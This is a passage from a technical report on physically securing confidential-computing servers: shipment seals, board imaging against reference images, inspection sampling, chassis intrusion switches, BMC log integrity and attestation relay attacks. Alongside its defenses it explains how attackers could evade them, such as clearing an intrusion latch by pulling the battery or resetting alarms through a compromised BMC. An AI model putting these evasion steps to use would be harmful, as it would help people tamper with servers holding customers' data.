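The factory closes each crate with a numbered seal and sends the numbers to the buyer separately from the goods. Each person who takes over the shipment signs for it and notes the seal's condition. Before opening a crate, the buyer checks the number on its seal against the factory's list. If the seal numbers travel on the packing slip, an attacker with blank seals can replace both the seal and the slip.

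Freight companies already follow security standards, which mainly address theft. ISO 17712 grades the mechanical seals on shipping containers by how much force they withstand, and the Transported Asset Protection Association, an industry group, publishes requirements for warehouses and trucks. Strong locks and guards help against both theft and tampering, but counting crates on arrival reveals only theft, because an attacker who plans to fit an interposer needs the server to arrive on time and looking untouched.

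Location tracking has a similar limit. A tracker on the truck is useful for detecting unplanned stops, but it does not show what happened during a planned night in a depot. Unexplained time matters because an attacker who wants an attestation key has to open the server and power it up, which takes time. An operator can therefore keep a processor out of the confidential fleet if its unexplained time exceeds a limit, perhaps an hour.

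Most delays don't involve tampering, so that rule will exclude some untampered servers from confidential computing. The cloud provider loses little, because it can still use them for ordinary work that never relies on the processor's attestation key.

### Spare parts, returns and disposal

Spare parts usually arrive on their own, not installed in a server that could be used to verify them. A platform certificate covers a spare only after a technician has installed it and someone has issued a delta certificate, which records whatever the part reported. Seagate's drives can prove their origin in any host that runs the right software. For a part that cannot do this, the operator depends on buying from the manufacturer, keeping the sealed package closed until the repair, and logging who took it from the store. These controls matter because an attacker who fitted an interposer to spare memory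 in the warehouse would not need to enter the server hall.

Servers also leave the data center and come back, for example after a repair at the factory. When a server returns, its old certificate will still be valid, and will still match if the manufacturer changed nothing. Even so, the operator should treat the machine as a new delivery, because it has been out of the operator's sight for weeks.

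Disposal is the least developed stage. Cabre and colleagues describe a hardware and firmware function that, with the owner's authorization, removes data, keys and credentials before a machine changes hands. It does not remove the secret that the chip maker fused into the processor.

The platform certificate also remains valid after the server is retired. The Trusted Computing Group does not expect it to expire during the machine's normal life. It lists compromise of the issuer and replacement of the TPM or its endorsement key or certificate as reasons for revocation, but not sale, theft or scrapping. A discarded server can therefore keep passing the manufacturer's check in somebody else's hands, so the operator has to keep its own list of retired machines and make sure that every system that admits servers to the fleet consults it.

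## X-ray and optical inspection of boards against reference images

An inspector can find a part that reports no identity, such as a memory interposer, by photographing or X-raying the circuit board and comparing the result with a golden reference (an image or measurement of a known good unit).

Electronics factories use X-ray and optical inspection to catch bad soldering and missing parts. Most published experiments come from that work and measure how well a system finds accidental defects, which can occur anywhere on a board. An attacker chooses the place and shape of an implant with inspection in mind, so these detection rates probably overstate how well inspection would find tampering.

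Electrical tests leave larger gaps than imaging does. In *The Big Hack Explained*, Mehta, Lu and colleagues (2020) reviewed ways to check circuit boards for implants. In-circuit testing probes points on the board, and functional testing runs the board on simulated inputs. Both detect only implants that change something under test, so they may miss a device that only listens. The researchers concluded that visual inspection could potentially find every type of implant if the inspector combines several kinds of imaging, although it can't confirm that the board works as it should.

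### From reference to alarm

The reference can be a physical board, a set of images, the bill of materials (a list of every part and its position) or the design files, which also describe the wiring on each inner layer. The imaging method determines which differences an inspector could notice. The times below are Mehta and colleagues' estimates for taking one image.

| Method | What it shows | Time | Main weakness |
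|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Parts and markings on the surface | Seconds | Struggles with anything smaller than the printed text |
| Optical microscope | Pins, scratches and fine surface wiring | Minutes | A large board needs many images, stitched together |
| Structured light | The height of everything on the surface | Minutes | Cannot read part numbers |
| X-ray tomography | Inner layers, solder joints and hidden parts | Hours | Produces false marks around dense metal |

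A single X-ray image is much quicker to take than a tomography scan, but everything along the beam overlaps in it. Tomography combines many such images, taken from different angles, into a computed three-dimensional model.

The comparison itself is simplest as a subtraction. Let *G* be the golden image and *I* the image of the board under inspection, after software has laid one exactly over the other. For each pixel *p*,

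*D*(*p*) = *I*(*p*) − *G*(*p*),

and the software flags the pixel if the size of *D*(*p*) exceeds a threshold *t*. The sign is useful as well. Edula, Badwe and Bagade (2026), in *RefDiffNet*, split the difference into a positive part, max(*D*, 0), and a negative part, max(−*D*, 0). On their photographs of bare boards, extra copper stood out in the positive part and missing copper in the negative part. An inspector looking for implants would care most about extra material, although a swapped part can leave traces in both.

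Plain subtraction fails easily, because a slightly different lamp or a small misalignment changes pixels all over the board. Edula and colleagues reduce the effect of lighting by subtracting from each pixel the average of the 7-by-7 block around it and dividing by that block's standard deviation. Fridman, Rusanovsky and Oren (2021), in *ChangeChip*, published a complete procedure, with code, that deals with both problems:

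1. Cut the board out of the background in both images.
2. Find distinctive points in each image, match them, and use the matches to shift, rotate and scale one image onto the other. Drop any match whose second-best candidate is nearly as close as the best.
3. Adjust the tones of one image until both have the same distribution of light and dark. X-ray images can skip this step.
4. For each pixel, record the color and brightness differences in the 5-by-5 window around it.
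5. Sort all pixels into groups with similar differences, and give each group *C* a score, the average squared difference over its pixels and the three color channels: score(*C*) = (1 / 3|*C*|) Σ (*I* − *G*)².
6. Discard the lowest-scoring groups as noise, color the rest by score, and show the result to an expert.

The software flags differences from the reference image, but only a person who knows the board can tell whether a difference is a changed part or a reflection.

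Lowering *t* reduces missed detections (altered boards that pass) but increases false alarms (good boards that are flagged). No setting eliminates both unless the images differ only where somebody has altered the board. Fridman and colleagues therefore advise taking both images in the same place under the same lighting, even though their software corrects for differences.

### Resolution and scan time

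Resolution is the smallest detail an image can distinguish. In tomography it depends on the size of the voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, and a feature needs to be larger than a voxel to show up reliably.

*Printed Wiring Assemblies (PWA) and Counterfeit Detection using Non-Destructive X-ray CT Analysis* (Walker, 2022) describes a scan at Sandia National Laboratories of a 16-layer board measuring 11 by 16 inches, roughly the size of a server board. The team needed a resolution of 12 to 16 microns to check the copper rings, some as narrow as 25 microns, around the plated holes that connect the layers. At that resolution the scanner could not turn the board through a full circle, so they reconstructed the image from about 275 degrees of rotation. They scanned a dense region around one programmable chip and compared the layers with a golden copy and with the design files. The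 differences included a broken trace and a ring below the minimum width, which the team attributed to poor workmanship.

Scanning that whole board at 12 microns would produce a much larger dataset, about 130 billion voxels or roughly 270 gigabytes at two bytes each. This is consistent with Mehta and colleagues' remark that one sample can easily produce hundreds of gigabytes. The University of Florida's *X ray Tomography Applications for Electronics* (2021) gives a time of more than 150 hours for about 50 scans, or about three hours each.

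Newer scanners are faster on small areas. An article published by ASM International, a society for materials engineers, describes a machine that images intact boards with half-micron voxels in as little as a few minutes per scan. It compares a 6-minute and an 87-minute scan of the same region and concludes that the shorter one is good enough to spot certain faulty solder joints. Covering a whole board still requires stitching many scans together. Even if each scan covered a full square centimeter, Walker's board would need about 1,100 of them, which would take nearly five days at six minutes each.

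The resolution an inspector needs depends on the implant. Finding a chip the size of a grain of rice, or a rerouted wire between layers, requires fine tomography. A memory interposer is as long as its socket and raises the module above its neighbors. Structured light measures heights to within a few microns and can model a board in minutes, so it should clearly show the raised module. A technician might also find the interposer by removing the module and looking at the socket. None of the experiments below included a memory interposer, so these expectations are based on its size.

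### What the experiments found

Fridman and colleagues tested their procedure on 20 pairs of images, 18 of photographs and two of X-rays. The software marked 87% of the pixels that had truly changed (recall), and 80% of the pixels it marked had truly changed (precision). Judged by eye, it marked every change, though in one pair it also marked differences that the experts classed as noise. Twenty pairs are too few to estimate a miss rate of a few percent. The team also set the noise cutoff separately for photographs and X-rays.

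Results are much worse without a reference image. In *PCB-MC*, Villa, Gibson and Talavera (2026) collected 615 images of 197 board designs and labeled 9,435 missing parts. They trained detection software on some designs and tested it on others, so that it could not memorize a layout. Standard detectors missed 87 to 93 percent of the missing parts, and a two-stage method built for the task missed 75 percent. Four methods that learn what normal boards look like and flag anything unusual missed all of them, because the images came from many different layouts and the software had no aligned image of the correct one.

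An added part is easier to see than a missing one, so these figures do not apply directly to implants. But the same difficulty arises, because software can find a small chip on a board without being able to determine whether the designer put it there.

A reference image helps less when the software has been trained on the same kind of board. Edula and colleagues gave several detectors an aligned reference image along with the image under inspection. On DeepPCB, a public set of bare-board images, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 94.4 to 97.8 percent for one older detector but only from 96.4 to 96.7 percent for a newer one. Bare boards carry no components, so the test covers wiring defects but not added chips.

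The claims most relevant to tampering are also the least certain. *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging*, a May 2025 preprint that had not been peer reviewed, describes software that analyzes the photographs factories already take. It learns the normal variation of a design from 20 to 100 reference boards, then looks for parts that are missing, extra, swapped or soldered on top of an approved part ("piggybacked"). Its author claims detection accuracy above 99.3 percent, false positives below 0.5 percent, false negatives below 1 percent, and analysis in under a second per board.

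The preprint does not state how many altered boards those rates are based on, so the individual cases are more informative. In production data, the software flagged a wire added between two points after assembly, a piggybacked part, and a microcontroller from a different maker than the one on the parts list. It also found a Vishay component that the records listed as Panasonic's because a supplier had mislabeled it. An attacker might make these kinds of changes, and the existing records had not revealed them.

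### What false alarms do to a fleet

It is unclear from the preprint whether its rates apply to whole boards or to individual components. If they apply to whole boards, an operator inspecting 10,000 servers, including 10 altered ones, would get about 60 alarms, of which 10 would be real. A small team could examine all of them. If the rates apply to components, a board with 2,000 parts would produce about 10 false alarms, and the fleet about 100,000.

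Factory experience suggests that most alarms are false. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, studied data from automated optical inspection, in which a camera system checks soldering and sends suspect boards to a person. About 99 percent of the flagged items in their data were false alarms (known in the industry as "false calls").

A second program could be used to discard the false calls. Pfab and Rothering set a realistic target of removing at least 40 percent of the manual work while missing no more than 1 percent of true defects. They warn that the data change over time, so a threshold that works at first may later fail. The program might also discard a call caused by an implant, because it learns from past defects and its training data are unlikely to contain one.

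*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) reports that one such filter, a second classifier, raised the F1 score from 46 to 78 percent on one dataset, but cautions that aggressive filtering may suppress genuine defects. Without filtering, however, inspectors who see hundreds of harmless alarms stop trusting the system. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (January 2026) calls this alarm fatigue and describes pairing a fast automatic screen with a slower, more accurate check, often by a person. For servers, the slower check could be an X-ray of the flagged region instead of the entire board.

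### Inspection on production lines

Optical inspection already runs at factory scale. EEJournal reports that assembly lines take high-resolution photographs of the top and bottom of every component, and that Cybord's software can analyze them as they are taken and make the placement machine discard a suspect part. The photographs of the underside are useful because it can't be photographed once the part is on the board.

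X-ray inspection is also moving into server production. Drives and Controls' *How to Achieve Next-Level Clarity for Complex GenAI Server Boards* (2025) promotes three-dimensional X-ray for AI server boards, where heat sinks cover many pins and solder joints. Both articles are enthusiastic accounts of commercial technology. Although they are good evidence that a manufacturer could inspect every board, they are weak evidence about how often inspection would catch a deliberate implant.

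Apple says it images the components of its Private Cloud Compute servers at high resolution before sealing each server, but it has not published detection rates. A manufacturer that photographs every part for quality control already has most of the data it needs for a tampering check. It would still have to keep the images, link them to serial numbers and photograph the parts again after delivery, because production-line images cannot reveal tampering that happens later.

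### What escapes inspection

Board imaging cannot detect changes inside a chip, because the package looks the same from outside. The thorough method is to remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with those of a known-good chip, as described in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). This destroys the chip, so it can only show that other chips from the same batch are probably sound. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues surveyed earlier methods and found none that detects every type of malicious change.

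Electrical tests leave a chip intact. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains how testers compare leakage current, timing and similar properties with a golden baseline to identify recycled or counterfeit parts. A small malicious circuit that stays idle during the test may change these properties less than ordinary manufacturing variation.

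Heat sinks and metal shields block cameras. X-rays pass through, but dense metal absorbs and scatters them, which leaves streaks and ghost images in the reconstruction. Walker reports that this makes boards with components fitted harder to examine than bare ones, and his team was still working on ways to remove these artifacts. An attacker who knows this could hide an implant next to a large power component. The operator can take the heat sink off, but someone then has to refit it correctly on every inspected server, which means handling the open machine one more time.

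A camera also cannot see the board's inner layers. In a disputed 2018 report, Bloomberg Businessweek described server boards implanted with chips, including some embedded between the layers, where only X-rays or similar methods would have shown them. Amazon, Apple and the manufacturer, Supermicro, all denied the report. Mehta and colleagues describe an active chip disguised as a simple passive component such as a capacitor. A photograph would match the reference, so an inspector would need a second kind of image to see that the package holds a chip.

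Legitimate boards of the same design can look different because manufacturers buy interchangeable parts from several suppliers, and those parts vary in size, finish and markings. If the software flags every difference, approved substitutes will overwhelm inspectors with false alarms. If it accepts this variation, an attacker can make changes that fall within the accepted range. The operator can narrow that range by requiring the manufacturer to record which supplier's parts went into each serial-numbered board, so that the software can compare the board with the correct variant.

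A stricter approach is to give every board its own reference. Manufacturing leaves random marks on a board's surface, and *PCB Surface Fingerprints Based Counterfeit Detection of Electronic Devices* (2017) matches them by normalized cross-correlation, a score that is 1 when two patterns agree perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated. I-Connect007's *X-rayted Files* describes the same idea with X-rays, using the bubbles in the solder and the exact alignment of parts as a fingerprint. *TREX-F* (Sarkar, Maitra and colleagues, 2025) proposes X-ray fingerprints against counterfeit boards. Replacing a soldered part melts the solder and should change its pattern of bubbles, so the record could reveal a swap even when the new part is identical to the old one. Fitting an interposer in a socket melts no solder, so the solder will still match the record after someone removes the interposer.

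A fingerprint taken at the end of the production line cannot reveal earlier tampering. If a factory worker has already added an implant, the fingerprint includes it, and the board will always match its own record. A golden board from the same line has the same weakness, because *I* and *G* both contain the implant and *D* is zero where it sits. The software that learns from 20 to 100 boards is vulnerable too, since an implant on enough of them would look like normal variation.

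Design files can serve as a reference that does not pass through the factory. Walker's comparison shows that even an untampered board will not match them exactly. The layers were shifted by one to three thousandths of an inch and rotated by about half a degree, and the factory had etched away slightly more copper than intended. An inspector has to allow for such errors and will miss any change smaller than the allowance. The operator has to keep its own copy of the files, because someone who alters the design before manufacture can supply altered files to match. The operator can also dismantle a few boards from different batches, including one it has been using as the golden reference.

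### How many boards to inspect

If inspection is slow, the operator will inspect a sample. Suppose *k* of its *N* boards are altered and it inspects *n* boards chosen at random. The sample misses every altered board only if all *n* come from the *N* − *k* good ones. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. When *k* is small compared with *N*, this is close to 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. Each altered board escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and all *k* of them have to escape. For a fleet of 10,000 boards the results are as follows.

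| Altered boards | Chance of finding one by inspecting 1,000 | Inspections needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 9,500 |
| 10 | 65 percent | about 2,590 |
| 100 | over 99.9 percent | about 295 |

Inspecting a sample of boards works well against an attacker who alters a whole production run, but it will probably miss a single altered server, and altering one server is enough to steal an attestation key.

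The formula assumes that inspection detects every altered board examined. If it detects each with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 1 − (1 − *dn*/*N*)^*k*. With *d* at 50 percent and 10 altered boards, inspecting 1,000 boards gives a 40 percent chance instead of 65 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes about 5,180 inspections. With one altered board, even inspecting the entire fleet gives a 50 percent chance.

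X-ray scans at the University of Florida took an average of three hours each, and at that rate 2,590 scans would occupy one machine day and night for almost 11 months. An operator would do better to photograph every board and X-ray only those whose photographs show discrepancies, those with a gap in their custody records, and a random sample of the rest. The sample has to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows which servers will be scanned can target others.

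If an operator finds an altered board while sampling, they should stop sampling and inspect every board, or at least every board from the same factory, shipment or warehouse. The altered board shows that somebody has tampered with the fleet, and any others are among the boards not yet inspected.

### Who holds the reference images

Mehta and colleagues distinguish manufacturers, who have the golden board, the parts list and the design files, from end users, who usually have none of these and can only list what they see and send the list to the manufacturer or an expert. A hyperscaler that designs its own servers is in the manufacturer's position. One that buys finished servers has to obtain the reference by contract, and then relies on a company that may have employed the attacker. In both cases, the hyperscaler's customers are end users.

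Owners have good reason to keep reference images secret, because a detailed X-ray model of a board is as useful for reverse engineering as it is for inspection. Asadizanjani, Shahbazmohamadi and colleagues (2015), in *Non-destructive PCB Reverse Engineering Using X-ray Micro Computed Tomography*, list cloning, counterfeiting and the search for vulnerabilities among the dishonest uses of reverse engineering.

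An outside verifier, such as a customer's auditor, can learn only as much as its access to the references and the servers allows.

| What the verifier has | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| The operator's statement that all boards matched | Nothing beyond the operator's word |
| A hash of the reference images, published before the servers arrived | The operator has not replaced the reference since then, though it may have been bad from the start |
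| The reference images and the operator's scans | The pictures match, though they may not show the servers in use |
| A trusted reference, and its own scans of servers it picked at random | Those servers matched on the day of the scan, and the sampling formula applies to the rest |

An operator can move a verifier to a lower row of this table without giving away the images. The verifier could bring its own scanner, work in a room the operator controls, and leave all images there under seal. It would pick the servers to inspect and, ideally, some boards to take apart as references. If the operator picked the reference boards instead, it could hide an alteration by supplying references that also contain it.

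## Chassis intrusion switches and management-controller logs

Photographs and X-rays show a server's condition on the day of the inspection. Many servers, including those in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, cover the months between inspections with a much cheaper device, a switch that registers when someone opens the case. The switch can't show what the person did inside.

### From the lid to the log

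The sensor is usually a small mechanical switch that the closed lid holds in place. A sensor that detects light inside the case can do the same job. Either one signals the baseboard management controller (BMC), which runs on standby power when the rest of the server is off. *Add chassis intrusion sensor daemon* (Xu, 2019) gives OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, a program that repeatedly checks this signal.

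When a server is unplugged, its BMC isn't running and can't read the intrusion switch. A latch, a small circuit powered by the same coin battery as the server's clock, can still record that the lid was opened. It changes state when the lid opens and stays that way until something resets it.

Open Compute Project's *Project Argus* (2023), a design by Cloudflare and Lenovo for a plug-in board that carries the BMC, specifies the electrical part of such a circuit. The *Intrusion Detection Guide*, a tutorial for OpenBMC developers, describes what the firmware then has to do. Together they give this sequence:

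1. While the lid is closed, the battery holds a signal line at 3.3 volts. When the lid opens, the voltage on the line drops.
2. The line leads to a dedicated input on the BMC or to a latch, which records the opening even if the server is unplugged.
3. When power returns, the BMC reads the latch and writes any opening to its log.
4. The BMC resets the latch. The reset takes about 10 milliseconds, and an opening in that time could go unrecorded, so the BMC reads the latch again before it ends the reset.
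5. The BMC goes back to watching the live signal, and sends an alert if the lid opens.

The Open Compute specification makes the intrusion signal optional, so a buyer has to ask for it.

### What the standards record

IPMI, the older standard for managing servers through the BMC, groups these events under "physical security". An Intel server-board manual, ManualsLib's *Chassis Subsystem*, lists chassis intrusion and "LAN leash lost", which the BMC logs when someone unplugs a network cable that was connected at BMC startup. "LAN leash lost" is useful because an attacker normally has to unplug the network cable to take a server out of its rack, even if he then gets into the case without lifting the lid.

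Redfish, the newer standard, comes from the industry group DMTF. It gives the chassis one of three states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Normal | The sensor detects no problem at the moment |
| HardwareIntrusion | A door, lock or similar barrier is in an insecure state |
| TamperingDetected | The sensor has detected physical tampering |

A separate setting controls how the state returns to Normal, which engineers call re-arming. With automatic re-arming, the state returns to Normal as soon as the sensor stops detecting a problem, so somebody can open and close the case and leave the state at Normal. With manual re-arming, it stays in the alarm state until a user resets it. OpenBMC's *intrusionsensor* documentation lists automatic re-arming as the default. On a server with this setting, an operator has to read the log as well as the current state to find past openings.

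An operator who wants tamper evidence should choose manual re-arming and check that it stays selected. The Redfish standard lets a client with sufficient privileges, such as an administrator, reset an alarm or switch re-arming back to automatic.

### How server makers implement it

Dell's *PowerEdge* support article lists one code for a case opened with the power on (SEC0031) and another for a case opened with the power off (SEC0033). Both put a message on the server's front display. According to HPE (2024), its servers log both the opening and closing of the access panel, even while the server is off, so an operator can see how long the case was open. They can send the alert to a remote log server, to monitoring software or by email.

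Manufacturers differ in how an intrusion alert is cleared. On three HPE storage models, closing the cover turns off the warning light but leaves the log entry, and HPE advises customers to clear the entry after opening the cover. Supermicro (2024) tells customers to reset the sensor in the BMC, which clears both the alert and the logged event. According to Nutanix's *Chassis Intrusion Feature* (2021), its servers have no physical reset button, so an intruder would also need an administrator's password to clear the alert. According to Netgate's *Re-arm the Chassis Intrusion Switch*, the Netgate 8300's fans run faster until someone re-arms the switch, which an administrator can do over the network.

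Some manufacturers let customers turn off chassis intrusion detection. ASRock Rack's *How to enable/disable the chassis intrusion function by IPMITool* (2025) describes a setting that stops the server from generating intrusion logs, and Supermicro has told a customer how to disable the sensor on an older board. The board described in Asus' *Knpa U16* manual ships with the function disabled by a jumper, a small plug that connects two pins. But a moderator on Dell's support forum wrote in March 2024 that the PowerEdge R7525 had no option to turn detection off (Dell, 2024).

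These options make sense for a customer who works with the cover off, but a hyperscaler that relies on the switch has to test it. The simplest test is to open the case on arrival and confirm that an alert reaches the central log. The operator can then compare each server's intrusion settings with the expected ones daily and investigate any change.

A battery-backed switch can also detect whether someone opens the server between the factory and the data center. HPE sells a configuration that ships with the switch enabled, so the customer can check the log on arrival. The log is better evidence than an intact crate seal, provided that nobody on the route could clear it.

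### Openings that leave no record

A latch loses its record when it loses power. An attacker who opens an unplugged server sets the latch, but he can then clear it by removing the battery, waiting, and putting the battery back. When the BMC next starts, it reads no record of the opening.

The *Intrusion Detection Guide* closes this gap with a token. The BMC writes 16 random bytes into memory that loses its contents without the battery. It saves a keyed hash of those bytes, which requires a secret key to compute, in its permanent storage. At the next start, it recomputes the hash from the battery-backed memory and compares the two. If they differ, the battery was removed or went dead. The BMC replaces the token every 15 minutes, so an attacker cannot write back an old copy. However, the key is also in the BMC's storage, so anyone who gains full control of the BMC can read it and forge a matching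 pair. The design is only a reference, and its author ran the software in an emulator.

Batteries also run down on their own. With the guide's assumed 220 mAh cell and 5 microamp latch current, a battery lasts 220 mAh / 0.005 mA = 44,000 hours, or about five years. That is roughly the working life of a server, so an operator should monitor the voltage, which the Open Compute module supports, and treat a flat battery as a possible chassis opening.

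The guide recommends a switch that completes a circuit while the lid is closed, so that a broken wire registers as an opening. In the Open Compute design, the signal is high while the lid is closed and would probably stay high if the wire between the switch and the board were cut. An attacker who reached that wire without moving the lid could disable the alarm unnoticed.

Drives and power supplies usually slide out from the front or back without moving the lid, and so do management boards in some designs. To prevent this, the Open Compute module has an internal lock, so a technician must open the case and lift a tab before the module will come out of the back. An attacker could also cut through the case or hold the switch down. Dell's repair steps include pressing the switch by hand to see whether the error clears, and anything that kept up that pressure would have the same effect. Installing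 a memory interposer normally requires lifting the lid because the memory sits underneath it, but the attacker does not need to release the switch.

A simple one-bit latch records that a chassis has been opened at least once since the last reset, but not how many times. Suppose a technician replaces a fan at 10:00 and the fleet software resets the latch at 16:00. If somebody opens the unplugged server again at 13:00, the latch does not change, and the reset clears the evidence of both openings. The operator therefore needs to reset the latch during the repair, immediately after an inspector has looked inside and closed the lid.

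### Who can change the log

Administrators are best placed to remove intrusion records. A password on the reset function stops an outsider who opens the chassis from clearing the alarm, but an insider with BMC access can clear it in seconds. Someone who can open a server, control its host software and administer its BMC can carry out a memory-bus attack and then clear the evidence.

An attacker may also take over the BMC remotely. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that let an attacker bypass the login in MegaRAC, a BMC firmware that AMI supplies to server makers. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) rates its severity 10.0, the maximum, and notes that a BMC operates outside the control of the host's operating system. On June 25, 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to be exploiting, with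 a July 16 deadline for applying the fix (NIST, *CVE-2024-54085*). It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

The flaw was in MegaRAC's Redfish interface, which is also the standard route for reading and resetting an intrusion alarm. An attacker who got past the login could in principle have reset the alarm with an ordinary command. Confidential computing is designed to withstand a hostile BMC. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen et al., 2023) lists only the processor and Intel's own signed software as parts that TDX trusts. The intrusion record has no such protection, because the BMC writes it.

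Root-of-trust chips reduce part of this risk. On the Open Compute module, a separate chip checks the signature on the BMC's firmware before letting the BMC start, then does the same for the host's start-up firmware. If the main copy fails the check, the chip tries a backup, and if that fails too, the BMC does not start. HPE builds a fingerprint of the genuine BMC firmware into the controller chip, and Dell stores read-only public keys in silicon to verify its firmware (*iDRAC9 Security Configuration Guide*, 2024). Google uses its Titan security chip to check the first start-up firmware that the processor loads, according to Aktas and colleagues.

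These checks make it much harder for an attacker to replace the firmware permanently. They do not stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in correctly signed firmware, as CVE-2024-54085 allowed, and they do not cover the log, which changes constantly and so cannot match a fixed signature.

Sending each entry to a separate computer protects the log better, because clearing the BMC does not remove entries already sent. HPE supports remote logging, and Dell's guide covers it over an encrypted connection. The administrators of the central log should not be able to open servers or administer BMCs.

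Linking the entries makes deletions easier to detect. Let *e*ᵢ be the *i*th entry and *H* a hash function. The BMC computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where ‖ means "followed by", and sends each result to the central log. If somebody removes the fifth entry from the server, every later hash will differ from the one the central log already holds. A signature on each hash, made with a key in a security chip, also shows which server sent it.

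Neither method recovers an entry that the BMC never made. An attacker who controls the BMC can suppress an alarm before it reaches the log or disconnect the BMC from the network. The operator therefore has to treat a BMC that stops reporting as a sign of a possible chassis opening. The firmware should also read the latch and send the result before it accepts any login. If the server also has a root-of-trust chip, this order gives an attacker little opportunity to interfere after an unplugged server restarts.

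### Matching openings to repair tickets

In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 servers, where technicians open each server once every two years on average, the operator would see about 137 legitimate openings a day (100,000 / 730). An alert that reports only that a case was opened is almost useless at that rate, because an attacker's opening would be one of about 138 that day.

The operator can make the alerts useful by matching each one to a repair ticket, which authorizes work on a particular server. A match should require the same serial number, a time within the ticket's window, and a technician whose badge opened the door to the server's room. Guards and cameras provide a separate check on the badge. Assume that 2 percent of legitimate openings have a missing or wrong ticket, perhaps because a technician opened the server next to the intended one. Assume also that loose covers and faulty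 switches cause one false alarm a year in 1 percent of servers.

| Event | Calculation | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate openings | 100,000 / 730 | 137 |
| Legitimate openings without a valid ticket | 137 × 2% | 2.7 |
| False alarms | 100,000 × 1% / 365 | 2.7 |
| **Alerts to investigate** | **2.7 + 2.7** | **About 5.5** |

A small team can investigate five or six servers a day. An attacker who opens a server without a ticket would stand out, and the team would probably inspect the server that day.

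A false ticket puts the attacker's opening back among the 134 or so a day that match a ticket. If the operator picks 5 percent of those at random for a second inspection, or about seven a day, it has a 5 percent chance of catching one false ticket and about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of catching at least one of ten. Checking every opening works better and is practical, since 137 inspections of 15 minutes each take about 34 hours of work a day across all the operator's sites.

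An attacker can also use a real ticket as cover. At 137 tickets a day, if each stays open for three days, about 411 servers have an open ticket at any moment, and anyone who can read the queue can pick one of them. Cutting the window to two hours reduces the number to about 11. Where the log records both the opening and closing of a chassis, unusually long openings are also worth investigating, such as a fan replacement that should take ten minutes but took 50.

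Technicians should not be able to create their own tickets. The fleet software can raise a ticket when a server reports a fault, assign a technician at random and send someone else to inspect the result. An attacker who controls the host software may still be able to fake a memory fault and so generate a genuine ticket for the server he wants, but random assignment means he cannot be sure that an accomplice will get the job. The operator can also test the part reported as faulty after it is removed and, if it works, should inspect the server again.

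### Logging an opening or acting on it

Most of the products above only log the opening and send an alert. A user on HPE's community forum (2019) asked how to make a server shut down or refuse to start after an intrusion alert, because a customer needed a system that issues digital certificates to be protected before anyone could read the log.

Oracle makes a server that will not switch on while its top cover is off and shuts down the host at once if someone removes the cover during operation. This stops an attacker from working on the live machine. But if the server checks only that the cover is closed, an attacker can fit an interposer with the power off, replace the cover and start the server normally.

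HPE's Server Configuration Lock stores a fingerprint of the server's configuration and asks for a password at start-up if the memory modules, processors, expansion cards, firmware or security settings have changed. HPE does not list an opened cover as a trigger, so the lock, like the component checks on arrival, would probably miss a memory interposer.

For confidential computing, the better response to an opened server is to revoke the certificate that admits it to the fleet. The service that issues keys can run on other machines and issue them only if the server's start-up records are correct, its BMC has reported recently, and nobody has opened it since its last inspection. An opened server can still run, but it gets no customer data until an inspector has looked inside and issued a new certificate.

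| Response | What an attacker can do after closing the lid | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log and alert | Use the server until somebody responds | A few minutes of staff time |
| Shut down | Restart the server with the interposer inside | A running workload crashes |
| Void the certificate | Run the server, but without new customer data | The server is idle until someone inspects it |

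Voiding the certificate does not protect the processor's attestation key, so the operator must also remove that processor from the list of processors its customers accept, at least until the inspection ends.

In the example fleet, this idles about 11 of 100,000 servers at any moment. False alarms account for about 5.5 of them, assuming each one idles a server for two days. Repairs account for another 5.7, assuming a new inspection and certificate add an hour to each of the 137 daily repairs.

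Mass false alarms are a bigger risk. If a faulty firmware update made 1 percent of the sensors report an open case, the operator would lose 1,000 servers at once, and a remote attacker could cause the same outage deliberately. The operator will want an override, but one that covered the whole fleet would hide a real opening just as a false ticket would. The override should therefore apply only to named servers, expire within hours and require approval from two people who cannot enter the server rooms.

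## Linking a machine's attestation to a known data center

A remote customer cannot see a server's seals or read its intrusion log, and the attestation report does not show which building the server is in. An attacker who owns a genuine server can therefore pass the customer's check and read the data off the memory bus.

Until recently, nothing in a TDX report from a Google Cloud confidential virtual machine tied the machine to Google. Google publishes the firmware that these virtual machines start from and signs the expected measurements, but its signature confirmed only which firmware was running. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual pointed out in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that anyone could start the same firmware in a basement and get a TDX report that looked exactly like one from a Google data center.

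### Relay attacks

If the verifier (whoever checks the evidence) also demands a signed statement from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified, an attacker can respond with a relay attack, forwarding the request to an honest machine elsewhere and passing back its answer. The random number in the request doesn't prevent this, because the honest machine signs a fresh answer to any number it receives.

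Rezabek and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, the mix-and-match attack. The attacker runs the confidential virtual machine on a server at home and rents another server in a real data center. When the verifier sends its random number, the home server produces a TDX report containing that number and the rented server's TPM signs the same number, so the verifier receives genuine evidence from two different machines.

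### Data Center Execution Assurance, step by step

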